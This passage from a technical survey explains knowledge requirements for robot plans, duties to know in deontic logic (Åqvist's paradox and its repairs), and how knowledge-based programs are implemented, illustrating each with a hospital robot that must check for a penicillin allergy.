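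Lochbaum uses these requirements to explain why people ask questions while they work. In one recorded conversation, an expert tells an apprentice to remove the flywheel of an air compressor. The apprentice asks how, and the expert tells him to loosen two screws and pull the flywheel off. The apprentice then finds only one screw and asks where the other is. In Lochbaum's account, he asks the first question because he lacks a recipe for removing the flywheel, and the second because he has not identified one of the recipe's parameters, the other screw.

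What counts as identifying a parameter depends on the purpose. Posting a letter to John's house requires the address, but to visit him it may be enough to know that he lives in the only yellow house on Cherry Street. Similarly, a robot can bring medicine to "the patient in bed 4" using only that description, but it cannot use the description to find the patient's chart if the hospital files charts by name.

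When somebody else performs a step, that person needs most of the knowledge it requires. Lochbaum builds on a model of shared plans by Grosz and Kraus, in which the members of a group must mutually believe in a recipe for the whole task. Mutual belief is like common knowledge, with belief in place of knowledge. A member who performs a step alone needs a complete plan for it, and the group must mutually believe that she has one, intends to carry it out and believes she can. If a nurse unlocks the fridge for the robot, she needs to know the code, while the robot needs only a correct belief that she knows it and will come. Lochbaum requires belief rather than knowledge because she considers knowledge too much to ask of people who work together, although their plan still fails if the beliefs are false.

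### Working backwards from the last action

An engineer can combine these ideas into a procedure for deriving what a plan requires.

1. For each action with which the plan can end, write down what the agent must know to perform it, using the ok(a) test.
2. For each item, find something that supplies it. This may be the agent's initial knowledge, an earlier action, a sensing action or another agent. If the plan uses a sensing action, it needs a branch for each possible result.
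3. Write down what the supplying step requires in turn, including its recipe, its parameters and its safety preconditions. Check that no step in between makes the agent forget the fact or makes the fact false.
4. Repeat until the list contains only things the agent knows at the start. If nothing supplies some item, the agent cannot rely on the plan.

The second step changes "knows that" to "knows whether". To take penicillin from the left cabinet, the robot must know that the penicillin is there. Since the penicillin may be in the right cabinet instead, an observation can guarantee only that the robot will know whether it is in the left one, so the plan must also cover the case where it is not.

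The robot's plan can end in three ways:

| Last action | What the robot must know |
|---|---|
| fetch substitute | K allergic |
| take from left | K(¬allergic ∧ left) |
| take from right | K(¬allergic ∧ ¬left) |

The robot can learn where the penicillin is by looking in the left cabinet, provided it knows which cabinet is the left one and that the hospital keeps penicillin only in the two cabinets. It can learn the patient's allergy status by reading the chart, provided it knows which chart is the patient's. If the robot has only a bed number, the engineer has to add an earlier step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. The table of correct actions did not show this requirement because its states were defined with the patient already identified.

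The procedure also shows which observation should come first. Since only two of the three endings require the location, the robot should read the chart first. It can then stop after one observation in states s1 to s4 and needs a second in s5 to s8:

½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 observations on average.

If the agent looks in the cabinet first, it still has to read the chart whatever it finds, so it always needs two observations. The average of 1.5 observations equals the number of bits needed to identify the correct action. Since a yes/no observation gives at most one bit, no other sequence of such observations could have a lower average.

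The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose reading the chart costs c, looking in the cabinet costs d, and the patient is allergic with probability r. Starting with the chart costs c + (1 − r)d on average, and starting with the cabinet costs c + d, which is never less. This assumes that each observation costs the same whenever the robot makes it. If the robot starts next to the left cabinet and the right cabinet is at the other end of the building, an early look could save a long detour, so the engineer has to compare whole routes.

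If the robot starts with the chart, it must also remember what it read until it reaches the cabinets. Moore gives this as a reason for including a form of introspection in his logic. An agent that already knows one fact and plans to find out a second must be able to work out that it will then know both.

### Comparing what a task requires with what a robot can know

Once an engineer has derived what a task requires a robot to know, they can compare it with what a given robot can find out. For this comparison, Brafman and Shoham defined the *knowledge complexity* of a task and the *knowledge capability* of a robot in *Knowledge Considerations in Robotics and Distribution of Robotic Tasks*. They based both concepts on knowledge-based protocols from distributed computing, in which an agent's actions depend on what it knows, and used them to divide tasks among robots automatically. Brafman, Halpern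 and Shoham (1998) later wrote a journal article on the subject, *On the Knowledge Requirements of Tasks*.

The hospital task shows why dividing a task calls for such an analysis. Suppose one robot can read charts but has no camera, and another has a camera but no access to charts. The first can serve every allergic patient by itself. Neither robot can find out enough alone to serve the other patients, although each can physically take a box from a cabinet. The engineer can let the second robot report what it sees, but then the first must also know that the report concerns the right cabinet and is still up to date.

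### Three ways of representing what sensing does

To automate such derivations, a program must represent what the agent knows and how actions change it. Every such representation raises the *frame problem*, which is how to work out what an action leaves unchanged without a separate rule for each fact. For example, the program has to infer that reading a chart doesn't move the penicillin.

Moore used the *situation calculus*, in which a situation is the result of a sequence of actions, and represented an agent's knowledge as a relation between the actual situation and those the agent considers possible. Scherl and Levesque later combined this approach with a solution to the frame problem. Suppose a button opens a door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. A robot that doesn't know whether the door is open considers two situations possible. When it presses the button, both change by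 the same law as the actual situation, so the robot knows that the door has changed but still doesn't know whether it is open. If the robot looks first, it can rule out one of the two situations. The plan "look, then press the button if the door is closed" therefore ensures that the door ends up open.

The door example comes from Thielscher's *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot*, which uses a different formalism, the *fluent calculus*. It describes a state explicitly as a collection of facts and gives each action two rules, one for what the action does and one for what the robot knows about its effects. It can therefore describe a robot that doesn't understand its own actions. Thielscher's robot Dumbie knows that the door is closed and that the button has something to do with it, but not that pressing the button always changes whether the door is open. After pressing it, Dumbie thinks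 the door may still be closed, even though it has opened.

Thielscher proves that Dumbie can never know that the door is open if it can only press buttons. A Dumbie that could also look would press the button and see the result, though it could not know beforehand that this would work. A second robot, Blindie, fully understands the button but cannot see the door, so it never finds out whether the door is open, however often it presses.

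In *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge during Planning and Execution*, Bacchus and Petrick (1998) replaced the possible situations with a representation made of four STRIPS-style databases, so that a planner could search it quickly. The first holds facts the agent knows, and the second holds facts whose truth value it knows or will learn. The third does the same for other values, such as the size of a file. The fourth records where the agent has a complete list of the things that fit some description.

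Their example is an agent that plans to list the files in a computer directory. While planning, it can record only that it will know which files are there. When it runs the command, it adds the file names to its known facts and marks the list as complete. It can then conclude that any file not on the list is not in the directory.

To stay fast, the databases accept only certain kinds of sentence. The database of known facts can hold "the penicillin is in the left cabinet" or its negation, but not "the penicillin is in the left or the right cabinet". The hospital example avoids this limit by using a single yes/no fact for the location, so that "not in the left cabinet" means the right one. Thielscher's two rules are better suited to an engineer who wants to find out whether a person or robot understands its controls well enough.

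Bacchus and Petrick also point out that a plan with a branch for every possible observation often becomes too large. The agent may then have to act before it has a complete plan, and this can make the goal impossible to reach. The hospital robot can safely read the chart before planning anything else, because reading changes nothing that matters. Opening a sterile package to see what is inside is riskier, because the robot may later need the contents to be sterile.

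### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing a plan that works

An agent may know that one of its possible plans would succeed and still not know which. In another of Thielscher's examples, a robot stands in front of two doors and knows that at least one is open, but not which one. In symbols, with ∃x for "there is an x such that", the first formula is true of this robot and the second is false:

K(∃x open(x))

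∃x K(open(x))

The first means that the robot knows there is an open door, while the second means that there is a particular door that the robot knows is open. The same difference applies to plans. The robot knows that one of the plans "go through door 1" and "go through door 2" will work, but it doesn't know which one. Likewise, everyone knows that some combination opens the safe, but this doesn't mean they know which one.

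In *Know-How*, Singh describes know-how as ability combined with knowing which action to choose. For a goal that takes several steps, the agent must be able to choose a suitable action at each one. He contrasts this with the approach of Moore, who starts from a given plan and asks what an agent must know to execute it. An agent can have know-how without a complete plan in advance, and Singh allows that it may be unable to describe what it knows how to do. Such an agent may therefore be unable to tell an observer its plan, even if it reaches the goal every time.

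If the robot at the two doors can look, it has know-how before it knows which door is open. It can look at door 1, go through it if it is open and otherwise go through door 2. It doesn't need to look at door 2, because if door 1 is closed, door 2 must be open. This plan works in every state in the robot's evidence set, so the robot knows that the plan works. At the start, the robot must know that one of the doors is open and that it will be able to see which.

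### Plans for several agents

When several agents work together, each needs to know its own part. In the full version of the Bob's room example from *I Would If I Could*, two robots in the salon have to carry a heavy oxygen tank to Bob's room, which they can do only by moving in the same direction. The room is one step to the right, or two steps to the left by way of a warm balcony. Robot 1 can move either way, but robot 2 can only move left.

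An administrator could give robot 2 the ability to move right, but this alone wouldn't get the tank to Bob in one step, because neither robot knows where it is. Robot 1 senses Wi-Fi signal strength, so it can recognise Bob's room but cannot tell the salon from the balcony. Robot 2 senses temperature, so it can recognise the balcony but cannot tell the salon from Bob's room.

Suppose the administrator instead lets robot 2 move right only when the robots are not in Bob's room. In this model agents always know which actions they have, so if robot 2 can move right, it knows it is not in Bob's room. Since it isn't warm, it must be in the salon. Robot 1 still cannot tell the salon from the balcony, so it doesn't know which way to go. The administrator can solve this by letting robot 2 move right only in the salon and telling robot 1 about this condition as well. Both robots then know where they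 are and can reach Bob's room in one step.

The robots thus get the knowledge they lack from the precondition of an action, not from a sensor. They also know beforehand that this change would let them succeed, so they could ask the administrator to make it. Similarly, Thielscher notes that a single robot that doesn't know whether an action is possible may learn something new just from being able to perform it.

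Finding a plan becomes much harder when agents reason about one another's knowledge. *Epistemic planning* is the search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal such as "the nurse knows that the robot knows about the allergy". For a single introspective agent, a program can always determine whether a plan exists. The hospital robot's evidence set, for example, is always one of the 255 non-empty sets of its eight states, so the search must end. With two agents, the search must also cover what each knows about the other's knowledge, what each knows about that, and so on without limit.

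As a result, whether a plan exists is in general *undecidable*, which means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. Researchers had already shown that the problem becomes decidable if the conditions and effects of actions concern only facts about the world and not anyone's knowledge. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that with two or more agents, the problem is still undecidable in a case between these two. In this case, actions change only what agents know, and their preconditions may mention an agent's knowledge of a fact but not knowledge about knowledge.

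The proof translates a known undecidable puzzle into planning. Each tile in a given set has one string of 0s and 1s above another, and the puzzle is to decide whether some row of these tiles, with repeats allowed, reads the same along the top and the bottom. For example, a tile with 0 above 01, followed by a tile with 11 above 1, gives 011 on both lines. In Achilleos's translation, the possibilities the agents consider form two branches, one for each line. The plan first adds tiles to the row, then removes matching symbols from the ends of both branches. It reaches its goal only if nothing is left over, so a program that could always tell whether a plan exists could also solve every such puzzle.

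A program can still find a plan if one exists, by trying all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the program may run forever if there is no plan. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, use machine learning to choose which sequences to try first. They represent what the agents consider possible as a graph, with possible worlds as points and each agent's uncertainty as links between them. A graph neural network, a model that takes graphs as input, learns to estimate how many steps separate such a graph from the nearest goal.

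The training examples come from the planner's own searches. Every graph the planner reaches is a separate example, so a single run can produce tens of thousands. At first the network learned distances that were valid only for problems with the same goal, so Briglia and colleagues added a description of the goal to each graph. They report that their planner handles larger problems better than the standard methods they compared it with. A wrong estimate can misdirect the search and slow it down, but the planner still has to check that a plan reaches the goal before accepting it.

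## Stating the requirement as a duty to know

People often state a knowledge requirement as a duty. A bank may decide that its guard ought to know about any robbery, or a hospital that its nurses ought to know about patients' allergies. To check such rules with a program, an engineer has to write them in logic, and the obvious way to do this leads to an absurd conclusion.

### Åqvist's paradox

Standard deontic logic writes O p for "it ought to be the case that p". O p is true when p holds in every *ideal* state, meaning one where all is as it ought to be. In 1967 Lennart Åqvist found a problem in combining this logic with a logic of knowledge. McNamara (2010), in *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)*, illustrates it with Jones, a bank guard. Let r stand for "someone is robbing the bank" and K r for "Jones knows that someone is robbing the bank".

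1. r. Someone is robbing the bank.
2. O K r. Jones ought to know that someone is robbing the bank.
3. K r → r. This is the knowledge axiom: Jones can know only what is true.
4. O K r → O r. This follows from line 3 by the rule that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.
5. O r. By lines 2 and 4, someone ought to be robbing the bank.

The unwanted conclusion depends on the rule used in line 4, which logicians call RM. RM follows directly from the definition of O. If Jones knows about a robbery in every ideal state, then every ideal state contains a robbery. The derivation doesn't use line 1, which only explains why anyone would accept line 2.

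Li, in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, sharpens the problem by adding that it ought to be the case that nobody is robbing the bank, O ¬r. This statement is clearly compatible with lines 1 and 2, but standard deontic logic does not allow contradictory obligations, so the three statements are inconsistent in it. A program that used this logic to check the bank's rules would therefore report an error where there is none.

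### A duty to know whether

Hulstijn, in *Need to Know*, blocks the paradox by replacing knowledge of a fact with knowledge of the answer to a question. Hulstijn combines standard deontic logic with a logic of questions, in order to specify what someone in a given role in an organisation needs to know. For a yes/no question, the duty is to know whether:

O(K r ∨ K ¬r)

Knowing whether there is a robbery doesn't imply that there is one, so the derivation no longer works. RM now gives only the trivial conclusion that it ought to be the case that there either is or isn't a robbery.

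A requirement derived from the agent's actions usually has this form already. Jones should call the police exactly when there is a robbery, so he must know whether there is one. When only one action requires knowledge, as with the cash machine, the duty takes the conditional form O(pay → K credit). RM then gives O(pay → credit), which is the bank's original rule.

The bank can still hold Jones to account under the new wording. During a robbery, knowing whether there is a robbery means knowing that there is one. If Jones doesn't know this, he has failed in his duty.

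A difficulty remains if we write the new duty in standard deontic logic and add O ¬r again. No ideal state then contains a robbery, and in each of them Jones knows whether there is one, so he knows that there is none. It follows that he ought to know that nobody is robbing the bank, even while someone is. This happens because the ideal states can differ from the actual state on whether there is a robbery, which is what Jones has to find out. The engineer can avoid this by comparing only states that agree with the actual state on that fact.

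### Other repairs and what they cost

One way to hold the facts fixed is to bring in time, and Åqvist later proposed a temporal solution. Suppose the robbers entered at 10:00 and Jones ought to know this by 10:01. By then nobody can change their entry, so we can limit the comparison to states with the same past. In the best of these, Jones knows about the robbery. We can also count something as obligatory only if it is not yet settled, so that the robbers' arrival is not obligatory but Jones's learning about it is. This works only for facts that are settled by the time the duty applies. It doesn't help with a duty to know that a patient will leave hospital tomorrow.

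Another option is to give up RM. But people rely on this rule for harmless inferences, such as the one from "the nurse ought to lock the cabinet and record the time" to "the nurse ought to lock the cabinet". Giving it up is not enough, either. Li points out that nobody can have a duty to know something false, since knowing it is impossible and "ought" implies "can". A logic of duties to know should therefore include the principle O K p → p. With this principle, a second problem follows:

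1. O K K p → K p. This is the new principle, applied to the sentence K p.
2. K p ↔ K K p. This follows from the knowledge axiom and introspection.
3. O K p ↔ O K K p. This follows from line 2, because logically equivalent sentences are obligatory together.
4. O K p → K p. This follows from lines 1 and 3.

So whatever someone ought to know, they already know, and nobody can fail in a duty to know. The derivation uses only the rule in line 3, which is much weaker than RM. Dropping introspection, as Ahrenbach does for pilots, would block line 2. But introspection can't be dropped if an evidence set defines what the agent knows, because such an agent always has it.

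Li's own repair, which builds on an idea of the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, splits knowledge into a belief and the truth of that belief, and applies "ought" only to the belief. "Jones ought to know that someone is robbing the bank" then means that someone is actually robbing it and that Jones ought to believe this. To express this, Li evaluates sentences at two states at once, the actual one and the one under consideration. The repair avoids Åqvist's paradox, keeps the principle that nobody has a duty to know something false, and allows people to fail in their duties to know.

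It has two problems. Knowledge becomes true belief, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. And in the ideal state of Li's example, Jones believes that someone is robbing the bank when nobody is, but a bank would not consider a guard with this false belief ideal.

We can also place the duty on whoever has the information. Xu Li and Réka Markovich develop a logic of the right to know in a conference volume edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023), *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. They distinguish four things that a patient's right to know a test result can mean:

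- The patient has no duty to remain ignorant of the result.
- The doctor has a duty to tell the patient.
- The doctor has a duty to tell the patient if the patient asks.
- The doctor cannot take away or alter the patient's right to be told.

Their logic deals with the third meaning. The right is to know whether something is true, and asking the question creates the duty to answer it. Announcements in this logic are always true, so a duty to announce a positive result doesn't imply that the patient ought to be ill.

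The difference between a right and a permission matters for databases. Suppose a user may know whether p but must not know whether q, and already knows that p and q are equivalent. If the user has only permission to know whether p, the database can refuse to answer. If the user has a right to the answer, no response complies with all the rules, so the designer has to change one of them.

Li and Markovich acknowledge the odd result that the doctor has a duty to announce whatever the patient already knows. They explain that such an announcement adds nothing, so any other announcement in effect includes it. A more practical limitation is that patients who don't know there is anything to ask about get little benefit from a right that depends on asking.

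The simplest solution for an engineer is to write "know whether" and hold the facts in question fixed. Li's repair is useful when a rule has to state that someone ought to know a particular fact.

### Duties that depend on knowledge

A duty can require an agent to know something, but it can also depend on what the agent already knows. *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, by Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, gives the example of Uma, a doctor whose neighbour Sam is ill. She has no duty to treat him as long as she doesn't know he is ill, but she acquires one when his daughter Ann tells her.

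To define such duties, Pacuit and colleagues give each complete course of events a value. An action is *good* at a given moment if all the best ways for events to continue include it. An agent has a *knowledge-based obligation* to perform an action if they know it is good. Treating Sam is good as soon as he is ill, but Uma has an obligation to treat him only once she knows this. Ann already knows that telling Uma is good, so she has an obligation to tell her.

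If we replace knowledge with justified belief, we get a *default obligation*, which new information can remove. Suppose Uma is about to give a patient a drug that usually works best, not knowing that this patient is allergic to it. She has a default obligation to give the drug. Rebecca, a nurse, knows about both the allergy and Uma's plan, so she has an obligation to tell Uma. Once Rebecca tells her, Uma's default obligation disappears, and she should give another drug. Grossi and co-authors (2021) later used the case of Uma and Sam in a logic in which obligations change when an agent learns something or when the facts change.

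Under these definitions, a person who would have an obligation when alone may not have it in a group. A man alone on a beach who sees a boy drowning has a default obligation to help. If fifty people are there, he may have none, because in some of the best continuations another person rescues the boy. The same is true of each of the others, so it may be that nobody has an obligation, although somebody ought to act. A hospital that tells "the staff" to check for allergies could have the same problem, and should instead name the person responsible.

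### How ignorance can cancel the duty to find out

If duties depend on knowledge, ignorance seems to cancel the duty that would have required finding out:

1. Uma has a duty to treat Sam only if she knows that he is ill.
2. She doesn't know this, so she has no duty to treat him.
3. Her only reason to find out whether he is ill was that she might have to treat him.
4. She therefore has no duty to find out, and can avoid such duties for ever by never asking.

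This may be acceptable for a doctor at home, who can't check on every neighbour, but not for a hospital robot that gives out penicillin without reading any charts.

The definition of knowledge-based obligation doesn't solve the problem, because it is based on what would be best given all the facts. If Sam is ill, it is best for Uma to treat him immediately. If he is well, it is best for her to get on with her day. A visit just to find out would take extra time in both cases, so it is never part of the best continuation. Uma therefore has no obligation to check on him under this definition.

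One solution is a *standing duty* to inquire, which applies before anybody suspects that something is wrong. Pacuit and colleagues give the example of Mary, who has a heart attack while in the hospital. The hospital cannot plead ignorance, because it has a duty to be aware of her condition at all times. They do not analyze this case formally, but describe the duty as setting up procedures that guarantee the doctor always knows when to treat a patient. Since staff may not all have the same priorities, the hospital also needs rewards and penalties that make them act as if they did.

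The standing duty avoids the circle because the hospital can have this duty without knowing that Mary is having a heart attack. It only has to know that she is its patient, and it knows this because it admitted her.

An engineer could therefore attach the duty to the act of admitting a patient. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) presents a logic for actions that create obligations. In its example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get it locked again. The obligation persists through later actions until something explicitly ends it, so the engineer doesn't need to restate it after every step. Similarly, admitting a patient could create a duty to know whether the patient needs treatment, which would last until the patient leaves. An agent knows when it is performing a conscious action, so it can know that it has the duty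 as long as it remembers admitting the patient.

The logic would need an extension for this purpose, because its actions make simple facts obligatory, such as that the door is locked. Kalala and colleagues also define something as obligatory when it is true in all situations the obligations allow, so RM holds. An engineer who wrote the new duty as "knows that" would therefore bring back Åqvist's paradox.

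### Objective and subjective oughts

A second reply to the circle is that "ought" has two senses. Uma ought to treat Sam given the facts, but she has no such duty given what she knows. In *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) make this distinction in *stit logic*, a logic of agents "seeing to it that" something is the case, and apply it to three puzzles by the philosopher John Horty.

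In one of these puzzles, a coin lies hidden on a table. An agent can bet that it shows heads, bet that it shows tails, or refrain from betting. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and refraining wins €5. The best action is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. Either way the best action is a bet, so the agent knows that it ought to bet. But it doesn't know which bet to make, and if it bets wrong, it gets nothing instead of the €5 it would have got by refraining.

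Ramírez Abarca and Broersen count this as knowledge of an *objective* ought, which depends on the actual state. For the *subjective* ought, they compare the results of each action in every state the agent considers possible. They rule out an action only if another is at least as good in all these states and better in some. The agent subjectively ought to do whatever all the remaining actions have in common. In the puzzle, they rule out none of the three actions, so the agent has no subjective duty to bet.

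To see what this means for a duty to inquire, suppose the agent in Horty's puzzle has a fourth action, which is to pay €1 to look at the coin before betting.

| Action | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet on heads | €10 | €0 | €5 |
| bet on tails | €0 | €10 | €5 |
| refrain | €5 | €5 | €5 |
| look, then bet | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Looking is never objectively best, because someone who knew all the facts would save the euro. The subjective ought doesn't require it either, since a blind bet on heads does better if the coin shows heads. If looking were free, the subjective ought would require it, because no other action could do better in either state. When finding out has a cost, we need a rule that also uses the probability of each state. If heads and tails are equally likely, looking has the highest average payoff, so the agent ought to look.

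*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) uses averages of this kind in a logic of what agents ought to do. The logic represents the possible results of each action, including what the agent would learn from it, and makes an action obligatory if no alternative has a higher expected value. One application is the *miners' puzzle*. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and rising water threatens both. Rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in and have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, and blocking the other saves none. If the rescuers block neither, nine miners survive.

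The numbers are the same as for betting and looking. Blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither, although they know this is not the best action given the facts. Someone who objects that they ought to block the shaft containing the miners is using the objective "ought", which the rescuers cannot follow.

Cignarale also gives an example similar to the case of Uma and Rebecca. Alice has to choose between two drugs. The first works almost every time but fails if the patient is allergic to it. The second works 40% of the time for everybody. If there is a 50% chance that the patient is allergic, the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second of 40, so Alice ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If she tells Alice, the expected values become 0 and 40 and Alice ought to give the second drug, so Bethany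 ought to tell her.

We can also use the same numbers to derive a duty for Alice to inquire. If she checks for the allergy first, she can expect 40 if the patient is allergic and 100 if not, an average of 70. This is 20 more than she can expect without checking, so she ought to check unless the drawbacks of checking outweigh this gain. Cignarale's logic currently treats all the states an agent considers possible as equally likely. For a rare allergy, this would make checking seem far more valuable than it is, so a hospital would need realistic probabilities.

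### Ignorance as an excuse

If the objective ought still holds when the agent is ignorant, the ignorance may excuse the agent for failing to fulfil it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give the example of doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but don't know how. The doctors should be excused for failing to stop it.

False beliefs can also excuse an agent. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, describe a patient who needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten in the past eight hours. The patient ate a full meal an hour before arriving, but the nurses' chart is wrong about this. The anaesthetist relies on the chart and gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. She caused the death, but it seems wrong to blame her, because she was justified in her false belief that the patient had fasted. Given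 that belief, she was even right to think that she ought to give the anaesthetic. The paper therefore adds a third kind of ought, based on which action has the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs.

In these logics, only ignorance of the facts can excuse an agent. Cignarale proves that agents always know what they ought to do in the sense his logic defines, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen build the same condition into their subjective ought. Neither logic can therefore describe a new nurse who knows about a patient's allergy but has never heard of the rule that she must report it.

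Whether ignorance is a good excuse should also depend on how it came about. If the hospital requires anaesthetists to ask patients when they last ate, and this one didn't ask, then the mistake in the chart explains her false belief but doesn't excuse it. A duty to inquire based only on expected value would not require her to ask if the chart has made her certain that the patient's stomach is empty, because by her own calculation asking would take time and have no benefit. A hospital therefore needs a standing duty to ask that applies even when staff feel sure, at least where a mistake could kill someone.

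## Writing the requirement into the agent's program

Once an engineer has derived what the robot must know before each action, the most direct way to build this into a program is to write it as a test, as in "if you know that the patient is allergic, fetch the substitute". A *knowledge-based program* contains tests of what the agent knows, and each such test is a *knowledge guard*. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1997) studied these programs in *Knowledge-based programs*.

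### The robot's program

A first version for the hospital robot could be:

1. Read the patient's chart.
2. If you know that the patient is allergic, fetch the substitute and stop.
3. Otherwise, look in the left cabinet.
4. If you know that the penicillin is there, take it. Otherwise, take it from the right cabinet.

This works as long as the chart is complete. If the page on allergies is missing, the robot doesn't know that the patient is allergic, so it goes on to step 3 and may give penicillin to someone it could kill. The mistake is to treat "does not know that the patient is allergic" as if it meant "knows that the patient is not allergic". A safer version gives each action its own guard, taken from the knowledge requirements derived earlier:

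| Knowledge guard | Action |
|---|---|
| ¬Kw allergic | read the chart |
| K allergic | fetch substitute |
| K ¬allergic ∧ ¬Kw left | look in the left cabinet |
| K(¬allergic ∧ left) | take from left |
| K(¬allergic ∧ ¬left) | take from right |

The robot repeatedly checks the guards and performs the action whose guard is true, until it has the medicine. Exactly one guard is true, whatever the robot has found out. If the page is missing, the robot keeps reading the chart, which is useless but safe. The engineer can add a line that makes it call a nurse.

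The program doesn't specify how the robot gets its knowledge. If the robot has already learned from a reliable message that the patient is allergic, it goes straight to the fridge, with no change to the program. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation*, count this among the main advantages of such programs. One program can describe the right behaviour under different assumptions, for example about how messages can get lost.

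A guard may only concern what the agent itself knows. The robot cannot carry out "if the patient is allergic, fetch the substitute", because the allergy is not part of its local state. It can act on whether it *knows* about the allergy, because that depends only on its local state.

### What such a program means

A computer can run an ordinary program as it stands. With a knowledge-based program, someone first has to work out when the guards are true, and the reasoning is circular. What an agent knows depends on which *runs* (complete courses of events) are possible, because its evidence set contains only states that can arise in some run. The possible runs depend on what the agents do, which depends on the guards, and the guards are about what the agents know.

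For example, a nurse who sees the robot going to the fridge knows that the patient is allergic if the robot goes there only for allergic patients. If its program also sends it there when a chart is missing, seeing it go there isn't enough for her to know. Whether a guard about her knowledge is true therefore depends on the robot's program as well as on what she sees.

Fagin and his co-authors avoid the circle by treating a knowledge-based program as a specification that an ordinary program may or may not meet. Van der Meyden and Vardi (2013), in *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, give a precise version of the test, which has four steps:

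1. Choose an ordinary program, whose tests concern only the agent's local state.
2. Work out all the runs that this program can produce.
3. Use these runs to determine what the agent knows at each moment.
4. Check that the ordinary program always does exactly what the guards prescribe, given this knowledge.

An ordinary program that passes the test is an *implementation* of the knowledge-based program. The test isn't circular, because its first step determines the agent's behaviour before anyone asks what the agent knows.

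However, some knowledge-based programs have several implementations and some have none. Suppose a variable x starts at 0, and an agent has one chance to set it to 1. Nothing else can change x. There are two ordinary programs to try, and the table compares each with two rules.

| Ordinary program | "If you know x will become 1, set x to 1" | "If you know x will never become 1, set x to 1" |
|---|---|---|
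| set x to 1 | The agent knows x will become 1, so the rule prescribes setting it. This matches. | The guard is false, so the rule prescribes leaving x alone. This does not match. |
| leave x alone | The guard is false, so the rule prescribes leaving x alone. This matches. | The agent knows x will never become 1, so the rule prescribes setting it. This does not match. |

The first rule has two implementations that do opposite things, and the second has none. Choosing the action by coin toss doesn't help, because the guard is either true or false when the agent acts, and the rule then prescribes only one of the two actions.

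An engineer could easily write a rule like the second one by accident. To avoid needless trips, they might tell the robot to fetch the medicine unless it knows that the medicine will reach the patient. Suppose nobody else can fetch it. If the robot is going to fetch the medicine, it knows that the medicine will arrive, so it shouldn't go. If it isn't going to fetch it, it doesn't know this, so it should go. The engineer can fix the rule by making the condition about the present, for example "fetch the medicine unless you know that the patient already has it".

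### When there is exactly one implementation

Guards about the present are not always enough. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs*, give an example in which x again starts at 0 and the agent can neither see x nor tell whether it has already acted. The program has two rules:

- If you know that x is not 1, set x to 3.
- If you know that x is not 3, set x to 1.

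Suppose the agent follows only the first rule. Then x is always 0 or 3, so the agent knows that x is not 1, which is what the first rule requires. The agent can't rule out that it has already set x to 3, so it doesn't know that x is not 3, and the second rule doesn't apply. Following only the first rule is therefore consistent. By the same argument, so is following only the second, which means the program has two implementations.

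A clock would remove the ambiguity. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, use two conditions that together guarantee exactly one implementation:

- No guard refers to the past or the future.
- Every agent always knows what time it is.

We can see why by building the implementation one moment at a time. The initial conditions determine which states are possible at time 0, and so what each agent knows then. This determines which guards are true and what the agents do, which determines the possible states at time 1. Since the agents know that it is time 1, what they know depends only on these states, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. No step leaves a choice, so exactly one behaviour is possible, though programmers can write it in many ways.

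If Knapp's agent had a clock, it would know at time 0 that x is 0. Both guards would then be true, and the agent could choose either action. The hospital robot's guards refer only to the present, so if the robot also counts its steps, its program has exactly one implementation.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Knapp and his co-authors describe a more general one from Fagin and his co-authors. Roughly, it requires that whenever an agent doesn't know something, a counterexample has already arisen. A standard example that meets this condition involves a sender and a receiver on an unreliable line. The sender repeats a bit until it knows that the receiver knows the bit. Once the receiver knows the bit, it sends confirmations until it knows that the sender knows this. This program has only one implementation, even though neither side has a clock.

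For other programs without a clock, de Haan, Hesselink and Renardel calculate the program's meaning iteratively in *Knowledge-Based Asynchronous Programming*. As Knapp and his co-authors describe the method, it starts by assuming that every state can arise, evaluates the guards on that assumption, works out which states can then arise, and repeats until a set of states recurs. Knapp and his co-authors object that this gives every program some meaning, even a contradictory one.

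Their own method works forward from what must happen and what cannot. Suppose the program instead has these rules:

- If you know that x is not 1, set x to 3.
- If you know that x is not 3, set x to 2.
- You may set x to 1 in any case.

The last rule allows x to become 1, so the agent never knows that x is not 1. As a result, x never becomes 3. The agent therefore knows that x is not 3, and x can become 2. With the original two rules, this reasoning cannot start, and an engineer should take that as a warning to rewrite the program.

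### Replacing guards by ordinary tests

To turn a knowledge-based program into one that a computer can run, an engineer has to find, for each guard, a test on the agent's local variables that is true exactly when the guard is. This can be hard, because agents often learn things in roundabout ways. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden use a *model checker*, a program that takes a model of a system and a claim about it and determines whether the claim holds in every run. Their procedure is as follows:

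1. Replace each knowledge guard by a variable, and write code that sets this variable from what the agent has observed. The code is a guess at when the guard is true.
2. Have the model checker test whether the variable is true exactly when the agent has the knowledge, at every moment when the program uses it.
3. If it is not, the model checker produces a run in which the two differ. Work out what went wrong and correct the guess.
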